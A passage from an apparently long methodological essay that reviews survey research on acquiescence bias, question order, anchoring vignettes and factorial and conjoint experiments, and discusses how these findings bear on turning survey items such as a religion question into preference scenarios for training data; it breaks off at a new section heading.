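The immigration figures in the second row may also make the agree/disagree format look worse than it is. The item-specific version asked whether the country should admit many, some, a few or no immigrants of a certain kind, while the agree/disagree version asked whether it should admit more. A person who thinks the country rightly admits many already would answer "many" to the first question and disagree with the second. The statistical model counts this as a flaw in the agree/disagree question, although the person's answers are consistent. The comparison about doctors is more convincing because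 the wording changed less.

Acquiescence also depends on who is answering. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a replication from August 2025 in which some people judged a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged its negation. Wording the claim positively raised agreement with it by about 12 percentage points on a cheap online platform, compared with about 5 points on a better panel.

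The replication also explained a puzzling result about education. The original experiment seemed to show the usual pattern of more acquiescence among less educated people, but its data included 14 respondents whose education level was coded as −3105, the platform's code for "none of the above". Without them, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce the most. That pattern appeared again on the cheap platform but not on the better panel, so the replication attributes it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. Attention checks did not fully remove the pattern.

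Some survey items are therefore better suited to conversion than others. Q6, the question about the importance of religion, is already item-specific. "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer" is an agree-disagree item, so a respondent who agrees out of habit will get a traditional label. The same respondent would have got the opposite label if the statement had said that the children do well.

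A poor item also limits how well any scenario can match it. If an item has a quality of .45, its correlation with even a perfect measure of the same opinion can't exceed .67, the square root of .45. So when answers to an item and a scenario disagree, the item may be at fault. People who habitually agree with survey statements can't do that when a scenario asks them to choose between two described actions, so the scenario may record their opinions better than the survey did.

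Disagreement with a survey item can mean several things. Saris and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, happy only slightly more than half the time, or so consistently happy that "generally" is too weak. People who disagree that children suffer when their mother works may think that the children benefit, that it makes no difference, or that it depends on who looks after them. A scenario writer has to write one answer for all of these people. "Take the job, it will be good for the children" attributes to most of them a view they never expressed. "Take the job if you want it, the children will be fine" would be safer.

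### What comes before a question

In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. 60.7% said yes when this question came before one about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious birth defect, and 48.1% said yes when it came after. About 84% said yes to the birth defect question in either order.

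Stark, Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 samples from 12 countries between 2013 and 2015 (*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, 2018). Asking about the birth defect first significantly reduced support for the married woman's abortion in 12 of the 14 samples. One of the two exceptions was a second American sample, where the 5.5-point difference could have been due to chance.

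| Sample | Yes, asked first | Yes, asked second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | 60.7% | 48.1% | 12.6 |
| United States, Gallup | 65.0% | 54.8% | 10.2 |
| Germany, GESIS panel | 77.7% | 56.9% | 20.8 |
| Denmark | 91.5% | 81.6% | 9.9 |
| Japan | 41.2% | 42.9% | −1.7 |

Nobody is quite sure why this happens. Respondents may assume that a researcher wouldn't ask the same thing twice, and conclude that the married woman's reasons don't include a birth defect. But when other researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, none mentioned birth defects. Another possibility is contrast, where wanting no more children seems a weaker reason after a very strong one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

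Both explanations require people to find the birth defect a much better reason than the wish for no more children. Stark and colleagues judged that this wasn't so in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where large majorities accept both reasons, but the effect appeared there too.

Question order can also bring a second principle to mind. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The earlier question seems to have made them think about fairness between the two sides. This shift is much larger than the one in the abortion experiment, and it is unclear which answer better represents people's views. Arguably the answer given after the earlier question does, because those respondents had considered more of what was relevant.

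A converted scenario usually has no question before it, but its opening sentences may affect answers in the way an earlier question would. If the holiday scenario begins with a colleague who had to work through Eid while the office closed for Easter, readers will probably think about equal treatment before they reach the decision. If it begins with a colleague who wants to swap Good Friday for a day at a music festival, the case for elective holidays will look frivolous. The two options and the respondent's answer to Q6 are the same in both versions.

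The abortion figures also show how much the choice of example matters. The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, without giving any circumstances. A writer who turns this into a scenario has to give the woman a reason. In the 1979 experiment, about 84% of people accepted one reason and 61% accepted the other, even when the less accepted reason came first. For at least 23% of the population, the writer's choice of reason would determine which option they prefer. A builder could write one scenario for each of several common reasons and use the respondent's position on the scale to decide how many scenarios get a permissive label. This still assumes that everyone ranks the reasons in the same order.

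### What readers fill in

Readers also respond to what they assume about details a scenario leaves out. In a well-known political science experiment, Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. They were less willing to attack if the description called the country a democracy. But readers who learn that a country is a democracy may also picture it in a different part of the world, and perhaps as richer or friendlier. Any of these guesses could reduce their support for an attack, so the result may not be due only to reluctance to fight democracies.

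Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave this problem a name and a test. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they differ only in what readers believe about the feature that the researcher meant to vary. In a simple case with one stated and one unstated feature, we can write the difference between the answers to the two versions as:

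difference = b × Δ(stated feature) + c × Δ(unstated feature)

Here Δ is how much readers' beliefs about a feature change between versions, and b and c are how much those beliefs affect the answer. Information equivalence means the second Δ is zero. If it isn't, the researcher observes only the sum and can't tell how much of it comes from b.

Suppose a builder writes one holiday scenario set in a hospital and another set in an accountancy firm, and support for elective holidays is 15 points higher in the hospital scenario. Part of that gap may arise because readers know that somebody has to work in a hospital on Christmas Day under any policy. If that knowledge accounts for 12 points, only 3 points reflect nurses caring less than accountants about religious holidays.

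Dafoe and colleagues propose detecting such guesses with placebo tests, which ask readers about features that the wording shouldn't affect. In the nuclear weapons experiment, the word "democracy" changed readers' beliefs about where the country was, which should have been the same in both groups.

Dafoe and colleagues also tried three remedies. Encouraging readers in general terms not to make such inferences didn't work. Stating background details worked for those details and closely related ones, but left readers' other guesses in place. Scenarios in which something close to chance decides whether the country has the feature in question worked better. They reduced differences in all the background beliefs, since readers had less reason to infer anything else from the feature. But they caused other difficulties, and a chance event like this would seem out of place in an everyday request for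 advice, such as one about annual leave.

The problem is slightly different in a preference pair because both answers respond to the same scenario. A guess about the scenario doesn't automatically favour either answer, but it does change which respondents would prefer each one. Readers of a scenario about "Amina, a nurse in Bradford" will make assumptions about her religion, pay and colleagues that they wouldn't make about "an employee". Her name also reveals her sex, which can affect judgments about fair pay. A devout Christian who would oppose the new policy at her own workplace might well support it for Amina.

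The options can also prompt guesses about management's motives. Some people will take "replacing religious holidays" as a sign that management is hostile to religion, while others will suspect a plan to save money. A respondent could oppose the policy for either reason, but only the suspicion of hostility has much to do with Q6. The writer could remove the worry about money by adding that the number of days off stays the same, but that wouldn't stop respondents from wondering why management chose the policy.

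### How much detail to add

If unstated features cause trouble, one possible remedy is to state more of them. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of making scenarios more or less concrete. They distinguish three choices that people often conflate: whether to present a situation as hypothetical, whether to name real actors such as an actual country or politician, and how much background to include.

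In a range of survey experiments, presenting a situation as hypothetical made no substantial difference to the results. Naming real actors changed the results in some situations, depending on what people already thought of those actors. Extra background reduced the effects of whatever each experiment was testing.

This is fairly reassuring about the common worry that people treat a made-up situation as a game. It is less reassuring about scenarios written by language models, which rarely leave out background. In the threshold model of choice, a is how strongly people's choices depend on the attitude. Suppose a person's attitude is one unit above the difficulty of the religious option. With a = 1, they choose that option 73% of the time. If a paragraph about the office, the manager's personality and a looming deadline reduces a to 0.5, they choose it 62% of the time, so the label is less accurate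 even though the subject and the difficulty haven't changed.

This extension is a guess, because Brutger and colleagues measured how detail weakens the effect of a feature the researchers varied, while a builder wants to know whether it weakens the effect of an attitude the respondent already has. Detail could affect the two differently. A detail that makes the religious meaning of a holiday vivid might even strengthen the link with Q6, whereas the same number of words about the manager's personality probably wouldn't.

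The findings on information equivalence and on detail support different advice, but they don't contradict each other. Readers can invent whatever a bare scenario leaves out, while a full one gives them more to think about besides the value in question. A detail is therefore worth adding when most readers would otherwise guess it, their guesses would differ, and the guess would affect their choice. By that standard, the holiday scenario should specify whether employees keep the same number of days off and whether the office would still close at Christmas. It can omit the company's name, the city and the manager's personality.

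Names, places and jobs are harder to leave out of training data than out of a survey, since real users often mention them. To include them, a builder could write the core of each scenario once and then randomly assign these details across several versions. The details would still prompt guesses, but those guesses would no longer correlate with one side of the survey item.

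## Anchoring vignettes and differences in how people use a scale

Two people can care equally about religion and still give different answers to Q6 if one is quicker to call things "very important". If people in one country use the top answer more freely than people in another, their answers reflect both what they value and how they use the scale. Survey researchers call this differential item functioning, which means that people at the same true level give systematically different answers to the same question.

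King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, where people live longer than anywhere else in India but report by far the most illness in health surveys. States such as Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Taken at face value, these answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three.

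### Rating Moses, Jane and Alison

Researchers usually try to reduce differences in how people use a scale by writing more concrete questions, which helps but doesn't eliminate them. King and colleagues proposed measuring these differences directly. Respondents first rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people from short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate the same fictional person should come from how they use the scale.

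The main example concerns political efficacy, or how much say people have in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them. Answers run from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). In all five vignettes, someone lacks clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help, but they put industrial development first. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

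In 2002, interviewers put these questions to 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans did. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed. 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

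There was no independent measure of political efficacy to check the corrected result against. It is persuasive mainly because it agrees with what we already know about the two political systems. A handful of provinces also can't represent either country. King and colleagues also acknowledge that the method measures only what the vignettes describe, which here is mostly influence through elections. A respondent who once got a road repaired through a cousin at the town hall has a kind of influence that none of the five characters has, and may have been thinking of it when answering.

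### Working out a corrected rating

The simplest correction discards the original number and records only where respondents place themselves among the vignettes. With Moses, Jane and Alison as the three anchors, the new scale has seven positions:

1. below Moses
2. equal to Moses
3. between Moses and Jane
4. equal to Jane
5. between Jane and Alison
6. equal to Alison
7. above Alison

With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions. Suppose two invented respondents, Wei and Carmen, answer as follows:

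| Rating of | Wei | Carmen |
|---|---|---|
| Own say in government | 4 | 3 |
| Moses | 3 | 1 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Alison | 5 | 4 |
| **Corrected position** | **4** | **5** |

Wei rates his own say higher than Carmen rates hers. But Wei gives everyone high ratings, and he rates himself the same as Jane, who thinks voting is futile. Carmen rates herself above Jane, so she has more say than Wei once we account for how each of them uses the scale.

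If we could treat the ratings as exact quantities, two vignettes would be enough. Set Moses's true level at 0 and Alison's at 1, and suppose that each respondent stretches and shifts the true scale in their own way. Then

true level = (own rating − rating of Moses) / (rating of Alison − rating of Moses)

This gives Wei (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5 and Carmen (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67.

Real answers don't always place a respondent at a single position. If Wei had given both Moses and Jane a 4, his own 4 could put him anywhere from position 2 to position 4. Ranking the vignettes in an unexpected order causes the same ambiguity. King and colleagues also tried asking people which character was most like them, but this worked less well, partly because respondents struggled to keep all the vignettes in mind at once.

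### A model with personal thresholds

Recoding also requires every respondent to rate every vignette, which takes up expensive interview time. King and colleagues therefore also built a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only some of the sample. It assumes that each person has a true level μ and perceives it with some random error:

perceived level = μ + error

The error has a standard deviation of 1. The person then turns the perceived level into an answer by comparing it with a series of thresholds, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, and gives answer k if the perceived level falls between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. An ordinary model for ordered answers uses the same thresholds for everyone. Here they depend on a person's characteristics V, such as country, age, sex and education:

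τ₁ = γ₁V

τₖ = τₖ₋₁ + e^(γₖV)

The γs are weights that the model estimates. The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order.

Self-ratings alone can't identify these thresholds, because a country where people give high ratings may have high true levels or low thresholds. The vignettes separate the two. Each vignette j has a true level θⱼ that is the same for all respondents, who perceive it with error and then apply the thresholds they use for themselves. (θ is the level of a fictional person here, whereas in the threshold model of choice it was the respondent's own attitude.)

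An ordinary model, controlling for age, sex and education, estimated that the Chinese respondents were 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans. The model with personal thresholds estimated that they were 0.36 below. The threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.06 lower in China. Someone whose true level is exactly on the Mexican threshold has a 50% chance of answering "no say at all" by Mexican standards, but only about a 14% chance by Chinese standards.

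King and colleagues could check the vignette model against an outside measure in a different survey, on eyesight. Respondents in China and Slovakia said how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and a random half also took an eye chart test. The Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the test. The ordinary model estimated almost no difference between the two countries (0.01 standard deviations), while the vignette model estimated a difference of 0.46 in the same direction as the test. This is better evidence for the method than the political example, although it compares only two national averages.

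### What the correction assumes

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the characters in the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same thing.

Response consistency would fail if people judged themselves more harshly or more leniently than the people in the vignettes. For example, someone who has stopped working early has a reason to describe their own health as poor, but no reason to exaggerate the problems of a fictional man with swollen legs.

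Vignette equivalence can fail in ways the writers don't expect. King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. In pretests, some people in sub-Saharan Africa saw running that far as a sign of oddness or even mental illness, so they judged the runner less healthy than someone who could run only five.

### Students' drinking and older people's health

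*Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) tested response consistency with a web survey completed by about 3,500 students at University College Dublin. Those who drank said how many drinks they had on a typical drinking day, and rated their drinking from "mild" to "extreme". They then rated the drinking of a fictional John or Mary, who had a stated number of drinks on a night out.

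Heavy drinkers were fairly lenient, but they were about as lenient towards John and Mary as towards themselves. Among students who had seven to nine drinks on a typical day, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of a character who had seven to ten. Among all students, 38.7% gave that character one of these ratings. The ratings matched less closely among students who had five or six drinks. Of these, 18.7% called their own drinking mild, but only 7.8% said the same of a character who drank that amount.

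The correction raised the correlation between self-ratings and the number of drinks from .64 to .74. It also changed the comparison between foreign and Irish students. Foreign students drank much less but applied stricter standards to themselves, so their uncorrected self-ratings understated the difference.

The formal tests were less favourable. If we assume that the number of drinks fully captures the drinking that students were rating, response consistency fails the test. Van Soest and colleagues reasonably object that this number leaves out how often students drink. Without that assumption, the model with response consistency scored better than the model without it on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity.

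*Slipping Anchor* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) reported a much less encouraging result from a study of health among older people in England. It used a survey from 2006 and 2007 in which people rated their own cognition (memory and concentration) and mobility, along with three vignettes for each. The survey also included nine tests of cognition, such as recalling ten words, and measured mobility with a timed walk and detailed questions about everyday tasks. The final samples were 1,782 people for cognition and 1,280 for mobility.

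Bago d'Uva and colleagues also used the test scores to estimate people's thresholds. If richer and poorer people with the same scores rate their own memory differently, and the scores capture all the real differences in memory between them, then they must be using the scale differently. Under response consistency, these thresholds should match the ones estimated from the vignettes. A weaker test checked only whether the distances between thresholds matched, which doesn't require the scores to capture all the differences in memory.

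The test of vignette equivalence checked whether all kinds of respondents saw the same gap between any two vignettes. Each p-value below is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if vignette equivalence held.

| What should be equal | Cognition | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for oneself and for the vignettes | .003 | below .001 |
| Distances between those thresholds | .287 | .026 |
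| Perceived gaps between the vignettes | below .001 | .001 |

Five of the six tests rejected their assumptions. The correction also lowered the correlation between self-ratings and objective measures, from .51 to .46 for cognition and from .42 to .40 for mobility.

A simpler check, of whether respondents ranked the vignettes consistently with the intended order, would have missed the problem. About 93% did so for cognition and about 95% for mobility, but people can agree that Eve has a worse memory than Sue and still disagree about how much worse.

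Some of the detailed results are based on few people. The vignettes suggested that white respondents had stricter standards than others, but the objective measures did not. Only about 1% of the sample was not white, which is roughly 20 people in the cognition study.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues consider the defence that these are very demanding tests of the method. A researcher may only want to know the direction of a bias, and the vignettes did shift the estimated effects of age and employment in the same direction as the objective measures. The objective measures may also be incomplete. If the memory tests miss some of the decline that comes with age, for example, older people will seem to be judging their memory too strictly when they rate it as poor. These points reasonably support using the method as a rough guide, but it is hard to defend correcting each person's rating when the corrections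 make the ratings less accurate overall.

The method probably worked better in Dublin because a drinking vignette can state how much the person drinks, while a description like "has difficulty paying attention" needs as much interpretation as the answer scale does. Even in Dublin, though, students judged the same number of drinks more harshly when the drinker was Mary than when it was John.

### Other countries and better vignettes

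Vignette equivalence is less likely to hold in comparisons between countries. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) tested health vignettes from major international surveys. Response consistency held fairly well, but people in different countries and social groups seemed to understand the same vignettes as describing different levels of health. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) studied people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them.

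Researchers have responded by trying to write and present vignettes better. King and colleagues originally recommended asking for the self-rating first. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, randomly assigned some people to rate the vignettes first, so that everyone in that group would have the same examples in mind when they rated themselves. Bago d'Uva and colleagues report that this order made the corrected answers more likely to show the relationships researchers expected, such as those between people's backgrounds and their political efficacy. This is useful evidence, but the same test would count against a method that correctly found an unexpected relationship.

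Researchers also disagree somewhat about how specific vignettes should be. Bago d'Uva and colleagues recommend naming particular activities and saying exactly how often problems occur. But *In Pursuit of Anchoring Vignettes That Work* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2018) tested three sets of health vignettes on 2,550 respondents in Wisconsin and found that general descriptions were less likely to violate the assumptions than ones that mentioned particular diseases. The two recommendations are compatible if what matters is whether readers share the relevant knowledge. Most people can picture climbing a flight of stairs, but someone whose father died of heart disease will read "heart disease" differently from someone who has never seen it.

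Pictures may help too. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) say that vignettes often violate the assumptions, and they test images that show different levels of health. Respondents could tell the levels apart more easily in the images than in written vignettes.

More recent health studies still rely on the assumptions. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, followed the evidence on general wording by using vignettes that described fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming a disease. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* lists ways personality could undermine the correction. For instance, conscientious people may judge their own health by a different standard than they use for other people's health.

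### Equal ratings and unequal strengths

Even a perfect correction would give someone converting survey items only a better rating. We can infer from Carmen's corrected position that she has more say than Jane and less than Alison, but not whether she would sign Imelda's petition. In the threshold model of choice, vignettes could improve the estimate of a person's attitude, but not the estimate of how hard a particular scenario makes it to act on that attitude. Maria and Jonas could have identical corrected ratings even though they want very different sums of money to miss church.

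The vignette studies do show that builders shouldn't treat the same scale point as the same strength of preference in every group. Suppose attitudes to religion in two countries follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. People in the first country switch from "not very important" to "rather important" at the average attitude, while people in the second switch one standard deviation above it. That difference is about as large as the one between the lowest Chinese and Mexican thresholds. Splitting the scale at its midpoint would then put 50% of people on the religious side in the first country and 16% in the second. If each person contributes one vote on the same preference pair, the best-fitting gap between the religious and secular answers is 0 in the first country and −1.7 in the second. Models trained separately on the two countries would therefore learn different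 preferences, even though the two populations have the same attitudes.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of which observed differences between countries are too large for scale use to explain. If attitudes to religion follow normal curves with equal spread, the shares of people who chose "very important" put Morocco 2.3 standard deviations above Germany, and the United States about 0.65. Correcting for a difference in scale use as large as the one between China and Mexico would remove less than half of Morocco's gap with Germany, but it could erase or even reverse the American gap. This doesn't show that Germans and Americans differ that much in how they use the religion scale. But Q6 alone can't rule it out, and a builder who trains separate German and American models is assuming that they don't.

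Comparing people only within each country would remove the differences between national averages but leave differences like the one between Irish and foreign students at the same university. Schwartz's method of subtracting each person's average rating corrects for people who rate everything highly, but not for people who have unusual standards for religion in particular.

A survey could include anchoring vignettes for Q6 itself. One might describe Sara, who attends services at the main festivals and prays when a relative is ill, and ask how important religion is in her life. But the importance of religion is harder to describe than a number of drinks, because respondents have to infer it from what Sara does. Skipping weekly services may suggest indifference in a village where everyone attends, but not in a city where hardly anyone does. If so, respondents would disagree both about how important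 religion is to Sara and about what "rather important" means, and the correction would treat both disagreements as differences in scale use.

### Understanding a scenario alike

A builder who wants to compare choices between groups needs scenarios that meet something like vignette equivalence. Suppose Moroccans oppose the holiday policy more often than Germans do. In Morocco, "religious holidays" would bring Eid to mind, while in Germany they would mean Christmas and Easter, which many people who never go to church spend with their families. Employees in the two countries would be giving up different things under the same policy wording, so we could infer little from the difference in opposition about who cares more about religion.

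This requirement applies only to comparisons. A scenario about Christmas can produce good labels for Germans even if it would puzzle a reader in Morocco, as long as nobody uses it to compare how devout the two countries are.

Asking readers in each country to rank scenarios by how much is at stake for religion would catch gross misunderstandings, like the one about running 20 kilometres. But the English respondents saw different gaps between the vignettes even though they mostly agreed on the order. Readers in two countries might agree that refusing a promotion over Sunday work is a bigger religious sacrifice than giving up a fixed holiday, but those in one country might think it slightly bigger and those in the other enormously bigger.

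## Factorial surveys and how well vignette choices match behaviour

In a factorial survey, researchers randomly vary the details of the vignettes and use people's ratings to work out which details they care about. Anchoring vignettes stay the same for everyone, so researchers can use them to see how people differ in their use of a scale. The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed factorial surveys in the 1970s to study attitudes and moral judgments. Many researchers now use them to predict behaviour instead, and some have checked those predictions against what people did.

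A converted scenario is also a vignette, with two courses of action to choose from. These checks therefore give some idea of how closely a respondent's scenario choice, even one they made themselves, would match what they actually do.

### Recovering weights from judgments

In *Why Should Women Get Less?*, Auspurg, Hinz and Sauer (2017) used a factorial survey to find out which wages people in Germany consider fair. One vignette described a 50-year-old woman with two children and no vocational training, who works as a clerk, has a lot of experience and earns 1,200 euros a month before tax. Respondents rated the pay from −5 (unfairly low) to +5 (unfairly high). Each of the 1,604 respondents rated 10, 20 or 30 vignettes, which produced 26,207 ratings.

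Pay, experience, occupation and sex are correlated in real workplaces but were almost uncorrelated in the vignettes, so a woman was as likely as a man to be highly paid. If respondents still rated women's pay differently from men's on average, the sex stated in the vignette must have caused the difference.

Regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the rating:

rating = constant + b₁ × woman + b₂ × ln(pay) + other features

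Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and ln is the natural logarithm. Auspurg and colleagues estimated b₁ at 0.233 and b₂ at 2.873. Both are positive, so respondents were more inclined to call pay too high when it was larger or when a woman received it.

The two weights together give the pay that respondents thought fair for a woman compared with an otherwise identical man. If both receive the same rating, the constant and the other features cancel:

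0.233 + 2.873 × ln(her pay) = 2.873 × ln(his pay)

her pay / his pay = e^(−0.233/2.873) = 0.92

So respondents on average thought it fair for a woman to earn 92% of what a man earns for the same work. The weight for a university degree was −0.631, and the same calculation implies that they thought it fair for a graduate to earn about 25% more than someone with no vocational qualification.

Respondents might have assumed that the women were less experienced or worked less hard, which would violate information equivalence. To check this, Auspurg and colleagues described employees with five, eight or twelve features. The fair pay ratio was .92 with five features and .91 with twelve, even though the longest descriptions included experience and job performance.

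Later in the same questionnaire, 94.5% of respondents said that an employee's sex should not matter at all for fair pay. They ranked it the least important feature. Male and female respondents nevertheless favoured men to about the same extent in the vignettes.

To have produced the whole gap, the remaining 5.5% would have had to believe, roughly, that a woman should earn less than a quarter of a man's pay. It is much more likely that many people said sex should not matter and then let it influence their ratings. Auspurg and colleagues suggest that people may have reported a norm they had learned was desirable, or that the employee's sex affected them without their noticing.

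A factorial survey could also estimate the exchange rates that Q6, the survey item on the importance of religion, leaves out. Suppose researchers offer people hypothetical jobs, randomly varying the extra pay and whether the shifts clash with church. If the clash lowers the log-odds of accepting by 2 and each extra 100 euros raises them by 1, then 200 euros makes up for the clash on average. With enough vignettes per person, researchers could distinguish Maria, who wanted 30 euros to miss a service, from Jonas, who wanted 300.

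### Swiss citizenship votes

A conjoint experiment is similar to a factorial survey but presents the features in a table instead of a paragraph, often with two tables side by side. In the forced-choice version, respondents must pick one of the two, much as an annotator does with a preference pair.

Vignette choices are commonly doubted for two reasons. Hypothetical bias arises because a survey leaves out much of the real situation and nothing depends on the answer. Social desirability bias arises when people give the answer that makes them look good. In experiments described in an earlier section, calling a situation hypothetical hardly changed the results, but those experiments compared surveys with other surveys. To measure either bias properly, researchers need to know what people did in a real situation and which facts they had at the time.

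Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, found an unusually good case for comparing vignette choices with behaviour. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted in secret. In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities about invented applicants, varying seven features that closely matched those on the leaflets.

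In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced the chance of rejection by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in Switzerland made almost no difference.

Each respondent saw one of five designs. A separate group of students and staff at a Zurich university completed only the forced-choice version. The table compares the 21 effects each survey estimated with the effects in the real votes. The correlation is between the rejection rates each survey predicted for the real applicants and those predicted by a model of the real votes.

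| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | .75 | 56% |
| Two tables, must choose one | 4 | 21 | .58 | – |
| Two paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | .49 | 63% |
| One table | 5 | 19 | .49 | 70% |
| One paragraph | 4 | 17 | .44 | 72% |
| Two tables, must choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | .23 | – |

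The best design came within about 2 percentage points of the real effects on average, but that average makes all the designs look more accurate than they were. Four of the real effects were between 15 and 19 points and most of the others were close to zero, so a survey that found no effects at all would have been wrong by only 3 or 4 points on average. The correlations and the largest errors separate the designs better, and the paired tables did very well on both. They reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though discrimination by origin is unconstitutional in Switzerland and respondents had good reason to hide it.

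The single-paragraph design looked most like the official leaflet, but it did worst among the designs in the main sample and showed no clear penalty for origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants made respondents pay more attention, since fewer of them accepted every applicant. That is plausible, but respondents in the paired designs saw two applicants on each of ten screens, so they also had twice as many chances to reject someone.

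The university sample shows the risk of validating scenarios on whoever is easiest to recruit. These respondents penalised Germans and Austrians but not Turks or Yugoslavs. The forced-choice design greatly exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland. When people have to pick one of two similar candidates, they may give weight to a feature they would otherwise ignore.

Even the best design underestimated how many applicants voters would turn down, predicting a rejection rate of about 21% when the real rate was 37%. Researchers call this a failure to match levels, meaning how many people act in a certain way. The Swiss survey did match effects well, meaning that it gave good estimates of how much each feature changes what people do.

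### German apprenticeships

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, found nearly the opposite. In 2022 they sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 German companies advertising apprenticeships. Some applicants had a German name and others a Turkish one. All had finished upper secondary school, and some had then dropped out of college.

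Eight weeks after each application, Forster and Neugebauer invited the employer to an online survey about recruitment, without revealing the earlier experiment. One respondent at each of 480 companies completed it and assessed eight applicants, for a total of 3,840 judgments. The vignettes were unusually elaborate, with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. Respondents first rated each applicant and then decided which ones to invite.

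| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having left college | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

The survey and employers' actual behaviour showed similar levels but different effects. Employers invited applicants with Turkish names less often, but later treated the two groups equally in the survey. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the survey estimate is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +2 points.

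Forster and Neugebauer measured how inclined each respondent was to give flattering answers, and the least inclined showed no more discrimination than the others. This counts against social desirability as the explanation, even though few recruiters want to tell a researcher that they discriminate. Respondents who took longer over the vignettes didn't show more discrimination either.

The result for college is harder to explain by embarrassment. Employers can openly care about an applicant's education, so Forster and Neugebauer predicted that the survey would match real decisions more closely on this feature. Instead, the survey showed a penalty that was absent from the real decisions.

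In *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, Pickett (2025) objects that the two experiments differed substantially. The names and photographs differed, the real applications contained details that the vignettes left out, and the recruiters knew that researchers could identify them. The survey also included applicants with better and worse grades than the field applicants, and some with less schooling. Only 310 of the 3,840 vignettes matched the field applicants in grades, family background and education, and recruiters judged most of those after seeing vignettes that didn't match.

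This last objection is the most serious, because the weight people give to one feature depends on what else varies. A recruiter comparing excellent grades with poor ones may hardly notice a name. Pickett adds that field experiments also have flaws, so we shouldn't assume the survey is wrong whenever the two disagree.

In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) point out that the real applicants also had competitors with various grades and qualifications, whom no researcher could control. Identical profiles would have made employers suspicious, and survey respondents always know they are in a survey. Controlling for individual names and photographs left the estimates practically unchanged, although the photographs affected invitations. Their original paper had also reported that the results of the two experiments were no closer when the analysis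 included only the first vignette or only companies that took part in both.

Pickett is right that "nearly identical" was too strong, and we can't tell from the study which difference between the experiments mattered. But this offers little reassurance to people who build training data, because a converted scenario is usually a few sentences long and resembles a real decision far less than these vignettes resembled a job application. If details such as a photograph or the range of grades can change the effects this much, we should expect short scenarios written by a language model to have the same problem.

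In *Too Soon to Dismiss?*, Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the original results did not hold up in every robustness check and that the effects varied between occupational fields. This counts against the general claim that factorial surveys are unsuitable for studying hiring, but it doesn't establish that they are reliable. A builder would need to know in advance which occupations they work in.

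### Emails, data donations and mice

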